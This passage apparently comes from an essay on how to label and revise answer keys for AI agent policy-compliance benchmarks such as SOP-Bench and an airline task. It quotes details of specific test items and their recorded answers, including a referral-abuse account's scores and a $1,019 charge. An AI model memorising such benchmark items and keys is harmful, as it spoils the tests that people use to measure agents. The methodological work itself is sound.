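| No reading of the policy allows the action | Cancelling a reservation that must stand | A violation, with the clause it broke |
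| The policy has two defensible readings | Free baggage allowances | Both readings, and the verdict under each |
| The policy leaves the choice to the agent | Suspending an account or sending a warning | Every permitted action |
| The record lacks a deciding fact | An order status that software had cut off | No verdict, and the missing fact |
| The key contradicts a clear rule | The negative tax subtotal | The corrected key next to the original |

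Im suggests going further and turning each clause of a policy into a check on individual actions, with the clauses that need interpretation kept separate. Reviewers could then dispute one clause without casting doubt on the rest. Keeping each annotator's first labels after a dispute is settled also helps. Im published those first labels, and without them nobody could have discovered that the ranking on policy compliance depended on the labels settled by discussion.

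A label should also record which version of the policy it applies to. Another SOP-Bench task concerns people who abuse a referral scheme. Under its original rule, the agent had to act on whichever category of behaviour scored highest. One account scored four points for "no violation" and three for misleading advertising, yet the recorded answer was to close the account. The maintainers later changed the rule so that any category serious enough for closure takes priority, and they left the answer as it was. Taking no action on the same account was therefore right under the first version and wrong under the second.

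Xiao and Cai therefore distinguish two kinds of revision. Correcting a key or a grader leaves the task unchanged, so researchers can rescore old responses. Adding a rule creates a new task, so researchers need to collect new responses. For example, if the airline policy were revised to require agents to find the cheapest arrangement, a charge of $1,019 would be a mistake only for agents that had read the new version.
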